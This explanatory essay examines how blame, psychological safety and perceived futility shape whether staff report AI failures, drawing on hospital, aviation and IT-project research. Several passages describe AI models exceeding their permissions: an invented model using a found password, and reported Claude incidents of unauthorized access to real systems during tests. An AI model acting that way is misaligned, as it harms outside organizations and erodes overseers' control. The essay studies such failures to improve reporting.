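# How organizations' responses to AI failures shape what gets reported

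## How an AI failure becomes a report

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence depend on people to tell them when it goes wrong. An AI failure is an event in which a model or AI system acts against what its makers or users intended, whether or not harm follows. Someone has to see the failure, recognize it and report it. People's willingness to do that depends in part on what the organization did to the people, project and model involved in earlier failures. Researchers have studied this effect for decades, mostly in hospitals, aviation and ordinary companies, but they know much less about it in AI companies.

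In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that develops AI models is reading a test log. The model's task was to repair a broken data pipeline. Partway through, it reached a database it had no permission to read. It searched nearby files, found an administrator's password in an old configuration file, and logged in. Nobody had given the model that password or told it not to use passwords it found. The repair worked, the test software marked the run as a pass, and no data was lost.

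Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude, the company's model, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

### From noticing to disclosure

An engineer has to notice a failure before she can report it. When a test passes, she has little reason to read the log, and even less if the last colleague who questioned a passing result spent two weeks justifying the question while a launch was delayed. People on such a team learn to check only the score.

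Even a company searching for failures can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while staff were assembling material for METR, an outside organization that tests AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In this case, the company's response to known failures made it more likely to notice others later.

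The second step is telling a colleague or a manager. This takes a minute, but the engineer may have to admit her own part in the failure, because she set up the test and the password may be hers. Cusin and Goujon-Belghit's *Error reframing* reviews research on workplaces with no tolerance for error. Employees there hide errors, which the literature calls face saving, because they fear looking incompetent, losing career opportunities or losing the support of their group. Managers then know less about the errors and what led to them. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up brings no punishment or humiliation, makes employees less likely to hide errors.

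Suppose she tells her manager. The manager still has to escalate the report, which means passing it to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. A manager who took the blame for the last delay can easily delete the password, rerun the test and close the matter instead. That fixes the local problem, but the people deciding whether to release the model never learn that it uses passwords it finds. Early warnings inside a company, such as those at OpenAI in 2026, can stop at the manager even when the employee who raised them did everything right.

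The last step is incident disclosure, which means telling regulators, affected parties or the public. By this point, executives and lawyers usually make the decision instead of the engineer, and they will remember how the previous disclosure hurt the organization. They can also disclose only part of what happened. In the cases of unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

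Modest losses at each of the four steps can add up to a large one. If, for illustration, four in five failures passed each step, about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would reach the outside world. The reporting rate, the share of noticed failures that people report, excludes failures nobody noticed, so a team can have a high reporting rate and still miss most of its models' failures.

People other than the engineer can also witness a failure. A red team is a group assigned to find a model's failures before others do. An outside evaluator is an organization, independent of the developer, that tests the developer's models or investigates its incidents. A deployer is an organization that uses a model in its own work or products, and its staff and customers see behavior that no test covered. Some of these witnesses can publish without going through the developer. The UK AI Security Institute,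 a government body, did so in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of the institute's 43 test runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

### Error, violation, failure, incident

People use "error" and "failure" loosely, and specialists have not fully agreed on definitions either. According to the book chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, there is no universally agreed definition of error, though most people accept that it involves some kind of deviation. Van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, in *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (2005), count a deviation as an error only if it is unintended, which separates errors from violations. Horvath (2020), in *Learning from Errors and Error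 Management Culture in Teams*, also distinguishes an error from a failure, which in this literature means a bad outcome. An employee who miscalculates a figure in a report has made an error, but if she catches it before anyone relies on the figure, no failure follows.

The terms "incident" and "hazard" come from safety regulation. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" for an event that caused or could have caused harm, and "hazard" for the condition that made it possible. They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and offer theirs as a working definition.

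| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An unintended deviation from a goal, rule or standard | An administrator forgot that the password was in the file |
| Violation | An intended deviation from a rule or norm | The administrator knew, and left it there to save time |
| Failure (in error research) | A bad outcome | None, since nothing broke |
| AI failure | A model acts against what its makers or users intended, with or without harm | The model logged in with the password |
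| Hazard | A condition that can lead to an incident | A live password in a file the model could read |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The login |
| Incident | A near miss or an event that caused harm | The login |

An AI failure therefore need not be a failure in the older sense. This matters for reporting because events that do no harm are common and easy to leave unreported. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, an organization that hears only about harmful incidents misses most of the incidents it could learn from.

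The line between error and violation is also less clear than it looks in the table. *A New Look at Errors* gives the example of a driver who speeds to catch a flight and crashes. The speeding was deliberate, but the driver neither intended the crash nor thought it likely. Many rule-breaking shortcuts at work, such as putting passwords in configuration files, are also deliberate but taken without intending or expecting harm.

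### What changes when a model acts

When a nurse gives the wrong dose or a pilot pulls the wrong lever, they have usually departed from a known standard. A report can then say who did what, even if it remains unclear who deserves the blame. When an AI system fails, the immediate act is the model's, and the human contributions are spread across earlier decisions and actions.

The four Claude incidents, for example, all took place in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to a misunderstanding with the partner. The error could also be attributed to whoever configured the environment, whoever failed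 to check it, or whoever trained a model that would carry on attacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise names several causes, including a failure of operational security and two faults in the model's behavior, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

It can also be unclear whether such an event is a failure. The model was told to attack a network that it was also told was simulated, so one could call the attack obedience. Anthropic tested this interpretation by altering a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. This is fair evidence against the obedience interpretation, at least for that transcript. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned, meaning out of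 line with what their makers intend, but narrow in scope, since the models never strayed from the exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

It took a research team and follow-up experiments to reach that verdict, and the engineer with the log has neither. She can tell herself that the model was resourceful, that the instructions were poor, or that the test environment was at fault, and each may be partly true. A person who already expects trouble for speaking up will find this ambiguity convenient, and so will a company. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers took advantage of unclear federal requirements on safety defects by denying that defects existed, giving the regulator confusing answers and arguing that the problems were not safety-related. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same issues the regulator had identified.

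### Where the research came from

The study of error in organizations began with machines that people kept operating wrongly. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) traces a turning point to 1942, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why B-17 bomber crews so often crashed on landing. The switches for the flaps and landing gear were identical and side by side, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. Later work showed that many other "pilot errors" were also cockpit design problems.

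Human error became a standard part of accident investigation in the 1970s, after disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1982 Jens Rasmussen sorted errors by whether the person was acting on automatic skill, applying a stored rule, or consciously solving a problem. James Reason built on that scheme in 1990 and added violations. In 1997 Rasmussen turned from individuals to organizations and proposed that pressure for efficiency and people's wish to save effort gradually push everyday work toward the limits of safety, without anyone deciding that this should happen.

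*Human error* (Reason, 2000), which deals most directly with reporting, contrasts a person approach, which looks for the careless individual, with a system approach, which asks how and why the defenses failed. In the system approach, most accidents combine a front-line act with what Reason calls latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers put in place long before, such as the password in the configuration file. Organizations can find and fix these conditions before an accident, but only if people report mishaps and near misses, and people report only where they trust the organization. Reason therefore called for a just culture, with a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cites an estimate from aviation maintenance that about 90 percent of quality lapses were blameless.

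Michael Frese studied errors in the training of office workers in new software. In the early studies, published from 1991, trainees received difficult tasks, little guidance, and slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Comparison groups typically followed step-by-step instructions designed to prevent errors. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found that trainees encouraged to make errors did better by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.80 on tasks structurally unlike those in the training. Results varied considerably, and in two studies the comparison group did clearly better, by 0.50 and about 0.75 standard deviations.

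These experiments measured how well people learned a skill when their errors had no consequences, not whether an employee will tell a manager about an expensive error. The underlying idea carried over to organizations. It holds that an error is separate from its consequences, and that people can do useful work after the error and before the consequences follow.

### Prevention, management and blame

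Horvath describes this as a chain from action to error to consequence. Error prevention tries to stop the action from becoming an error. Error management accepts that errors will occur and tries to detect, discuss and correct them before they do damage. Van Dyck and colleagues give the examples of the Undo function in software and one pilot cross-checking another. For the invented developer, prevention would mean clearing passwords out of every file a model can read. Management would mean an alarm when a model logs in with an unexpected credential, a quick way to reverse what it did, and a habit of talking about such events.

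Van Dyck and colleagues advise organizations both to prevent errors and to plan for handling the ones that occur, and a company testing AI models probably needs to do both. They object to relying on prevention alone because errors happen anyway, and a company that has planned only to avoid them has no good way of handling one. An official goal of zero errors also makes reporting harder, because every report is evidence that somebody missed the goal.

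How an organization treats people after an error is related to, but separate from, whether it focuses on preventing errors or managing them. In a blame-oriented response, the organization mainly looks for a person at fault and a penalty, while in a learning-oriented response it mainly looks for causes and changes to the system. Cusin and Goujon-Belghit pair blame with prevention and learning with management, but allow for a mixed approach in which an organization first tries to avoid errors and then learns from those that occur. The pairing is common but not necessary. The invented developer, for example, could lock down its passwords and also thank the engineer for finding one. Over time, an organization's responses create an error climate, which is a group's shared expectation of what happens to someone who makes or reports an error.

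Blaming individuals is more emotionally satisfying than blaming institutions, and more legally convenient, as Reason grants. Cusin and Goujon-Belghit note that managers also worry that a tolerant workplace will become lax. When an AI fails, organizations can also be tempted to blame the model. The developer in the invented case could only retrain its model to leave passwords alone. No employee would suffer, but the file, the permissions and the test that passed the run would stay the same.

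Some organizations want to use the same reports for both learning and punishment. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few had both goals, because the two require opposite designs. People will not volunteer information to a body that may fine them for it.

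## How a person decides whether to report a failure

Employees often keep quiet about problems even when nobody has threatened them with a fine or dismissal. *Error reporting in organizations* (Zhao and Olivera, 2006) divides the path to a report into three phases: detecting the error, assessing the situation and choosing a response. The framework draws partly on research into discretionary behavior, meaning things employees can choose whether to do. Even when a company requires reports, an employee who is the only witness to a failure can usually choose not to report it.

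In the invented case, the engineer detects the failure when she sees in the log that the model logged in with a password nobody gave it. She then assesses how serious the failure is, how a report would affect her and her colleagues, and whether anyone would find out if she said nothing. Finally, she chooses whether to report the login, mention it to a friend on the team, delete the password and rerun the test, or close the log. The ambiguity of AI failures matters most during the assessment, when she can still decide that there is nothing to report.

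### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the choice for someone who has noticed a failure of her own and cares only about the consequences for herself. V is the value she gets from reporting, such as relief, credit or seeing the problem fixed. R is the penalty if she reports the failure, and C is the penalty if she conceals it and someone else discovers it. The probability of that discovery is d.

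If she reports, she gets V − R. If she conceals, she can expect to lose d × C. She therefore reports if

R < V + dC

or, put in terms of the chance of discovery, if d is greater than (R − V) / C.

| Policy | V | R | C | She reports if d is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 5 | 10 | above 0.30 |
| Tougher on all failures (5 added to both penalties) | 2 | 10 | 15 | above 0.53 |
| Lenient toward those who report | 2 | 1 | 10 | anything, even 0 |

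Getting tougher on all failures discourages honesty, as the second row shows, even though a manager may hope to encourage it. The engineer is certain to bear the extra 5 if she reports the failure, but if she conceals it, she bears the extra 5 only if someone finds out. With R at 10, the company would have to raise C to about 27 to bring the threshold back down to 0.30.

The decision depends on how the penalty for a reported failure (R) compares with the penalty for a concealed one (C), after discounting C by the chance that nobody discovers the concealment. The company can encourage reporting by punishing concealment more, looking harder for it, or lowering the penalty for reported failures, as immunity policies for people who report do. When discovery is very unlikely, C hardly matters, and only a lower R or a higher V will produce a report.

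### Where the expected penalty comes from

The values in the calculation are the engineer's beliefs, and the penalty she has in mind is often informal. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Interviewees could give several reasons for staying silent. Of the 40, 30 percent mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent fear of damaging a relationship, and 22.5 percent fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion.

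The sample was small and fairly young, and the concerns ranged from pay to incompetent bosses, so these percentages may not hold for people reporting their own errors. The interviews suggest that much of R comes from coworkers. Milliken and colleagues argue that someone with a bad label loses coworkers' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well. A company can forbid retaliation and still not prevent this. The researchers also warn that frightened people tend to recall whatever fits their fear, so an employee may expect a much larger penalty than her manager would impose.

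People expect a smaller penalty for reporting a failure when they have psychological safety, the belief that speaking up on their team is safe. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) distinguishes psychological safety from permissiveness and from group cohesion, which can discourage disagreement.

She studied an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 of them responded. She asked, among other things, whether their team held mistakes against its members and whether it was safe to take a risk. Managers outside each team who received its work also rated the team.

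Safer teams reported more learning behavior, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated their own learning behavior and 0.60 when the outside managers rated it. The lower figure is more convincing because different people answered the two sets of questions. Members of the same team also tended to agree about how safe it was, while teams in the same company differed. An AI developer could therefore have one team that discusses its models' failures freely and another that hides them, under the same official policy.

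Teams felt safer when their leaders coached them and when they had adequate resources, information and rewards. These findings are all correlational, however, and learning well may make a team feel safer. Edmondson measured talk about errors as one part of learning behavior and did not count what share of errors people reported. Field studies of error climate come closer to measuring that share.

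Beliefs about the penalty also spread beyond a single team. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* describes "organizational silence", in which many employees withhold concerns because they believe that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. The paper traces this silence to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy.

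Employees can come to believe that dissent is punished even when nobody has been punished. In one of their examples, an employee voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some coworkers conclude that the dissent was the reason and tell others. At an AI company, an engineer who objects to a release and later moves to another project could start the same rumor, whatever the reason for the move. If employees then stay silent, managers may take their silence for agreement.

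*Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) describes the first empirical test of this theory, a role-playing experiment about a troubled software project. Organizational structures and policies, managers' practices, and demographic differences between employees and top managers contributed to a climate of silence and made participants less willing to report. Because the participants were role-playing, the experiment shows what people expect they would do.

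### What the calculation leaves out

Some employees never get as far as weighing costs. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, and identified five:

- The boss identifies with current practices and will take criticism of them personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over the boss's head.
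- You should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up hurts your career.

Someone following these rules may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, observe that speaking up can simply seem out of place.

People can bring such rules from home or school, but they can also hold them in common with coworkers. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Members of the same team or organization tended to hold similar rules, and these rules helped explain their motives for silence even after accounting for managers' openness and the organization's climate. Employees may therefore withhold criticism even when a manager sincerely invites it.

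The rule about solid data is a particular problem for AI failures. The engineer has only one strange log. To prove that the model tends to use passwords it finds, she would have to rerun the test many times under different conditions, and she may not have the time or authority to do that. If she waits until she can prove it, the company may release the model first.

The calculation also leaves out loyalty. A fifth of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet partly to avoid hurting someone else. One worried that going over her boss's head would make him feel she was "snitching" on him. In the invented case, the engineer may like the administrator who left the password in the file, and a report could expose that administrator.

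Organizations seldom punish an employee for not mentioning someone else's mistake, so for a person who only witnessed a failure, C is close to zero and the chance of discovery makes almost no difference. She reports only if V is greater than R. With the starting values of V = 2 and R = 5, she stays silent even if she is sure the failure will come out. Bystanders are also common. Of the 34 interviewees who had stayed silent about a problem, 26 indicated that coworkers knew about the same problem and felt equally uncomfortable raising it, so each person could wait for someone else to go first.

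### Bad news on software projects

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Researchers have studied it closely in software projects, which, like AI development, have deadlines and are hard for outsiders to assess. In one well-known case, Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and the technology company AMRIS set out to build a travel reservation system called CONFIRM, which failed at a cost of $125 million. Senior managers said they were surprised by the project's true condition and blamed employees for not telling them.

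*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviews about fifteen studies of misreporting on IT projects. By one estimate, six in ten status reports on high-risk projects are biased, and optimistic bias is twice as common as pessimistic bias. This estimate is rough because it comes from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers. In a survey covered by the review, people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport.

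Much of this misreporting falls between disclosure and concealment, a possibility the simple calculation leaves out. The engineer could describe the test result as "a minor permissions issue". Her manager would then have a report, and she would have an answer if later asked why she had said nothing, but the people deciding on the release would still not know what the model did.

People may also report a failure out of a sense of duty, but the effect of this motive is uncertain. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment on people's reluctance to report bad news about a project, and *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) describes a near-exact replication. In both, people who thought the news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it inside the organization. Those who felt more responsible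 were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command in the original experiment, but more reluctant in the replication. Appealing to people's sense of duty may therefore do little to get bad news to a manager.

Organizations can also try to raise the chance of discovery by checking more. Keil and colleagues studied this in a US state government, where an oversight board audited large software projects and could cut off their funding. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, mostly connected with nine of the projects. On some projects, the team considered the auditors' scrutiny unfair and useless, and became defensive in its reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, and the team's reports became even more guarded.

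The auditors tried to raise d, but they also raised R, because a candid report brought more scrutiny. The interviews show how this cycle can develop, but not how often it does. An AI developer could start the same cycle if it responds to a concealed failure by having a second team inspect everything the first team writes.

### When the penalty is a late launch

At an AI developer, the engineer may face no punishment for reporting the login. But the company may postpone the release while it investigates, and the delay will fall largely on colleagues who have worked toward the date for months. The last colleague to question a passing result kept his job, but everyone else had to wait for him.

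The calculation can include this if R has two parts:

R = P + wL

P is the personal sanction, L is the burden on colleagues, and w is how much that burden matters to the engineer, either because she sympathizes with them or expects them to resent her. If P is 0, L is 10 and w is 0.5, then R is 5, the same as at the starting point, although nobody intends to punish her. A promise of no punishment would not change her decision, because P is already zero. The company would have to reduce the burden a report puts on the team, for example by leaving time for investigations in the launch schedule.

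The penalty for concealment may also be smaller than in other workplaces. The test software marked the run as a pass, so if someone finds the login later, the engineer can say she thought the run had passed. If that excuse reduces C from 10 to 4, she reports only if the chance of discovery is above 0.75.

AI developers often keep transcripts of what their models do and can search them months later, as Anthropic did after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. This makes it more likely that someone will find a failure, but it may not make it much more likely that anyone will show an engineer saw the failure and kept quiet.

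Keil and colleagues list time urgency and the opportunity to shift blame among the factors that affected people's willingness to report bad news in laboratory experiments. An AI team close to a launch is short of time and can shift blame to the model, the test environment or an outside partner. The experiments used hypothetical projects, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent study with AI developers' staff.

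### Fear and futility

Edmondson proposed that people are likely to reveal an error if they believe that the team will not reject them for it and can put the information to use. An employee may keep quiet because she fears rejection, but she may also keep quiet on a team where she feels entirely safe if she thinks reporting is futile.

The calculation takes V as given, so it can show the effect of feeling that a report is pointless, but not how people come to feel that way. If the engineer believes a report will change nothing, V might fall from 2 to 0. With the original penalties, she now reports only if the chance of discovery is above 0.50, instead of 0.30. Cutting R to 1 no longer guarantees a report, because the chance must still be above 0.10. Even if the company cuts R to 0, she has no reason to report a failure that nobody else will find.

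Surveys suggest that people stay silent about problems at least as often because they think speaking up won't help as because they fear punishment. According to Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), 26 percent of respondents to the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey said they had withheld ideas or information about problems because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared personal consequences. In a study of a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear for not taking ideas to a direct supervisor.

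Whether fear or futility is the more common reason for staying silent depends on what counts as fear. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 25 percent of people cited futility, slightly more than cited fear of retaliation but fewer than cited fear of being labeled negatively or of damaging relationships. The interviews covered ideas and concerns of many kinds, and fear probably plays a larger part when someone has to admit her own mistake.

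Fear and futility also seem to affect different behaviors. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) separates voice, which is offering ideas and concerns, from silence, which is deliberately withholding them. The study pooled results from 162 papers and then followed employees for six months, according to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. People's belief that they could make a difference was more strongly related to voice, while psychological safety was more strongly related to silence.

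Similarly, *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis covering 63,134 employees, found that psychological safety accounted for a large share of the explained differences in how much employees stayed silent, while factors such as autonomy did so for how much they spoke up. An engineer who feels safe may therefore answer honestly when her manager asks about a failure in the log, yet never raise it herself because she expects the launch to go ahead anyway.

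To reduce the fear of reporting, an organization has to change what happens to an engineer who reports a failure, including how it affects her standing with colleagues. For instance, it can protect her identity or have managers thank her in front of the team. To reduce the sense that reporting is futile, it has to make sure that someone with the authority to act reads the report, and that the engineer hears what they decided and why, even if they decided to launch anyway.

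Charalambos Iacovou, one of the researchers on the state government study, argues in Carrier Management (2014) that executives who disregard warnings make employees more reluctant to bring bad news. Evidence from hospitals also supports answering reports. AHRQ, a US government health agency, summarizes a study of hospital staff surveys in which feedback about errors and organizational learning were the factors most associated with frequent error reporting. However, the staff only estimated how often people reported, and hospitals that already get many reports also have more to give feedback about.

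## What studies of other workplaces found, and why report counts mislead

Asking staff how often they report errors is unreliable, because people forget and may want to look conscientious. Counting recorded errors can also mislead, because nurses in a hospital unit with few recorded errors may be making few errors or keeping quiet about them. Edmondson came across this problem by accident, in research published three years before her study of the furniture manufacturer.

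### Hospital units that seemed to make more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with good leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. She compared eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators who worked separately from her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable events that harmed a patient and events that could have. The units' totals ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

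She also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. Contrary to her expectations, the investigators found more drug errors in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74 across the eight units. Detected errors correlated about as strongly with the quality of relationships on the unit and with how well members thought the unit performed.

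Sicker patients don't seem to explain why the better-led units had higher error counts, because the relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson took the severity of patients' illnesses into account. She concluded that an error count reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that staff on the better-led units were more willing.

Some of her best evidence came from a second researcher, who observed and interviewed staff on each of the eight units without having seen the error counts or survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error counts, with one unit clearly out of place. The nurse manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. On the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". According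 to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers of punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of more open ones often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

How each error came to light also supports her explanation. Errors that investigators learned of only because someone volunteered them were much more common on units with better coaching (a correlation of 0.79). The correlation was 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that also appeared in the charts, which depend less on anyone's willingness to talk.

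But with only eight units, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant, so the better-led units may have made somewhat more errors as well. Error counts had a correlation of 0.55 with survey answers about willingness to report and 0.44 with answers about whether people hold mistakes against you, but these were also not significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected, or tell from her data whether open units make fewer errors.

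The hypothetical AI developer could easily misread its own teams in the same way. If one team reports ten model failures a month and another reports one, the second team may have a better model or easier tests, or its manager may blame people who report failures.

### When a better climate goes with fewer reports

Several later hospital studies found the opposite relationship. Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, surveyed the staff of a Japanese university hospital and analyzed 1,500 responses. Departments with more psychological safety had fewer reported incidents per staff member, with a standardized estimate of −0.67, the strongest association of any factor in the study. The researchers suggest that improving psychological safety effectively reduces harm to patients.

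Hata and colleagues' data do not support so strong a conclusion. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2020 and the survey in April 2021, so a series of bad incidents may have made staff feel less safe. The count also came from incident reports, so a low number could mean that staff left incidents unreported. The researchers also dropped the survey question about whether a team holds mistakes against its members, the one most closely related to blame, because the answers did not fit with those to the other six questions.

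Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses on 125 units in 13 hospitals and treated fewer reported medication errors as evidence of greater safety. Edmondson's results suggest that this is risky, since nurses who were afraid to report errors would also report fewer of them.

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures of patient safety. They screened 573 papers and kept nine, eight of them from the United States. Five of the nine found a significant relationship. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine them in a meta-analysis, and they drew no clear conclusion.

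Two of the nine studies found that groups with more psychological safety reported fewer errors. One covered 318 employees of a nonprofit hospital, and the other covered nurses in Belgium and counted only treatment errors that had harmed a patient. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that teams that discuss errors openly may learn from them and make fewer. Such teams may also settle many errors in conversation without filing a report.

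The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Edmondson's investigators looked for errors every day and included those that had harmed nobody. Hata and colleagues counted only incidents that had affected patients. Injuries to patients are hard to hide, so a count of harmful incidents should depend more on how many errors people make and less on how willing they are to admit them.

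In another study in the review, researchers gave 78 staff of a radiation oncology department five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to causing harm than the last. Psychological safety made more difference to whether they would report an event the closer it came to harm. This complicates the explanation that fear matters most when an error is easy to hide, because the harmless near misses should then have shown the largest effect. Staff may have seen little point in reporting a distant near miss, however safe they felt. The department's physicians felt the safest of any profession there, yet other professions were more likely to use the reporting system.

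Studies that ask staff about reporting agree with one another more than studies that count reports. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, a 2026 review, links a lack of psychological safety to silence, underreporting and concealment of errors. Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke (2015), in *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals*, found that a substantial minority of employees said they would not report an error. But people do not always act as they say they will. Montgomery and colleagues note that attempts to get health workers to speak up have so far not succeeded, even though they were designed around what staff said was stopping them.

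Training may be more effective. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which incident reports rose after an awareness campaign and safety courses, and kept rising every year. In another study, respondents with training were almost three times as likely to submit incident reports as those without it, though people who take such courses may already have been more conscientious about reporting. The rise after the campaign is easier to interpret than a difference between two hospitals, because an awareness campaign is unlikely to make nurses commit more errors.

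### Injuries, infections and unreported accidents

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring outcomes that staff cannot easily leave off the record. Hofmann and Mark (2006) studied a random national sample of hospitals and defined safety climate broadly, to include open and constructive responses to errors as well as adherence to safety rules. Units with a better climate had fewer medication errors, nurse back injuries and urinary tract infections, and their patients were more satisfied.

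A nurse can keep quiet about a medication error, but an infection usually shows up in a patient's tests, and patients can judge whether they are satisfied. A good climate therefore seems to go with better care as well as different reporting. Hofmann and Mark also found that climate mattered more for medication errors and back injuries on units whose patients had more complex conditions. These findings are correlational, and a well-run hospital may have both a good climate and few infections because it has enough nurses. The broad definition of climate also makes it hard to tell how much the response to errors contributed.

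Studies of workplace accidents estimate the reporting rate more closely by asking employees about accidents they did not report. Probst and Estrada (2010, in Washington State University's *Workplace Safety Publications*) examined how underreporting varies with safety climate and with how supervisors enforce safety practices. In *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) studied the same question with 1,238 employees in 33 organizations.

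In one study, employees left fewer accidents unreported when their supervisors enforced safety practices. Underreporting also tended to be lower when the whole organization had a good safety climate, though this link was less consistent. According to CybSafe's summary of the study, supervisors' behavior mattered less in organizations with a good climate, so such a climate may partly make up for a lax supervisor.

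These results do not mean that punishment encourages reporting. A supervisor can insist that everyone wear a harness and still thank the worker who reports a fall. The invented developer could strictly enforce its rule against passwords in configuration files without penalizing the engineer who finds one. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because employees described both their workplace and their own reporting in the surveys. An employee who resents her supervisor may give negative answers about both.

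Accidents can also go unreported at a later stage. Probst's research group at Washington State University distinguishes employees who do not tell their employer about an injury from employers who do not tell the regulator. In a 2008 study of 37 construction companies, the group found significantly higher rates of underreporting at companies with a poor safety climate. AI failures can go unreported in either way too, so a regulator that receives few reports from a developer cannot tell whether the engineers or the executives kept quiet.

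### Company performance and experiments with new teams

Researchers have mostly studied whether error management makes companies and teams more successful. Van Dyck and colleagues surveyed 350 managers at 65 Dutch companies and 165 managers at 47 German ones. The managers rated 17 statements, such as "After making a mistake, people try to analyze what caused it." In both countries, companies with higher scores did better at meeting their goals. In Germany, they also had a higher return on assets, even after the researchers took the previous year's return into account. In the Netherlands, they did better on an index of how likely a company is to survive, though the researchers had this index for only 25 companies.

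The study measured performance and did not count errors or reports. The managers had in mind everyday mistakes, such as ordering the wrong supplies, that were not directly related to safety. The Dutch survey also included questions about error aversion, meaning how much strain errors cause and how much people cover them up. Error aversion had no significant relationship with performance. The researchers suggest that strain and covering up may be separate things that their questions wrongly combined.

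The findings are also correlational. Profitable companies may find it easier to be relaxed about errors. Controlling for the previous year's profits makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In interviews with 16 of the Dutch managers, one said they had stopped getting angry about mistakes because anger made people fearful and less open, so errors came to light later. At a retail company, workers had to stamp their work with an identification code, but they left it off so that nobody could tell who had made a mistake. Only one of the 16 said their organization had an explicit approach to errors, which was to prevent them.

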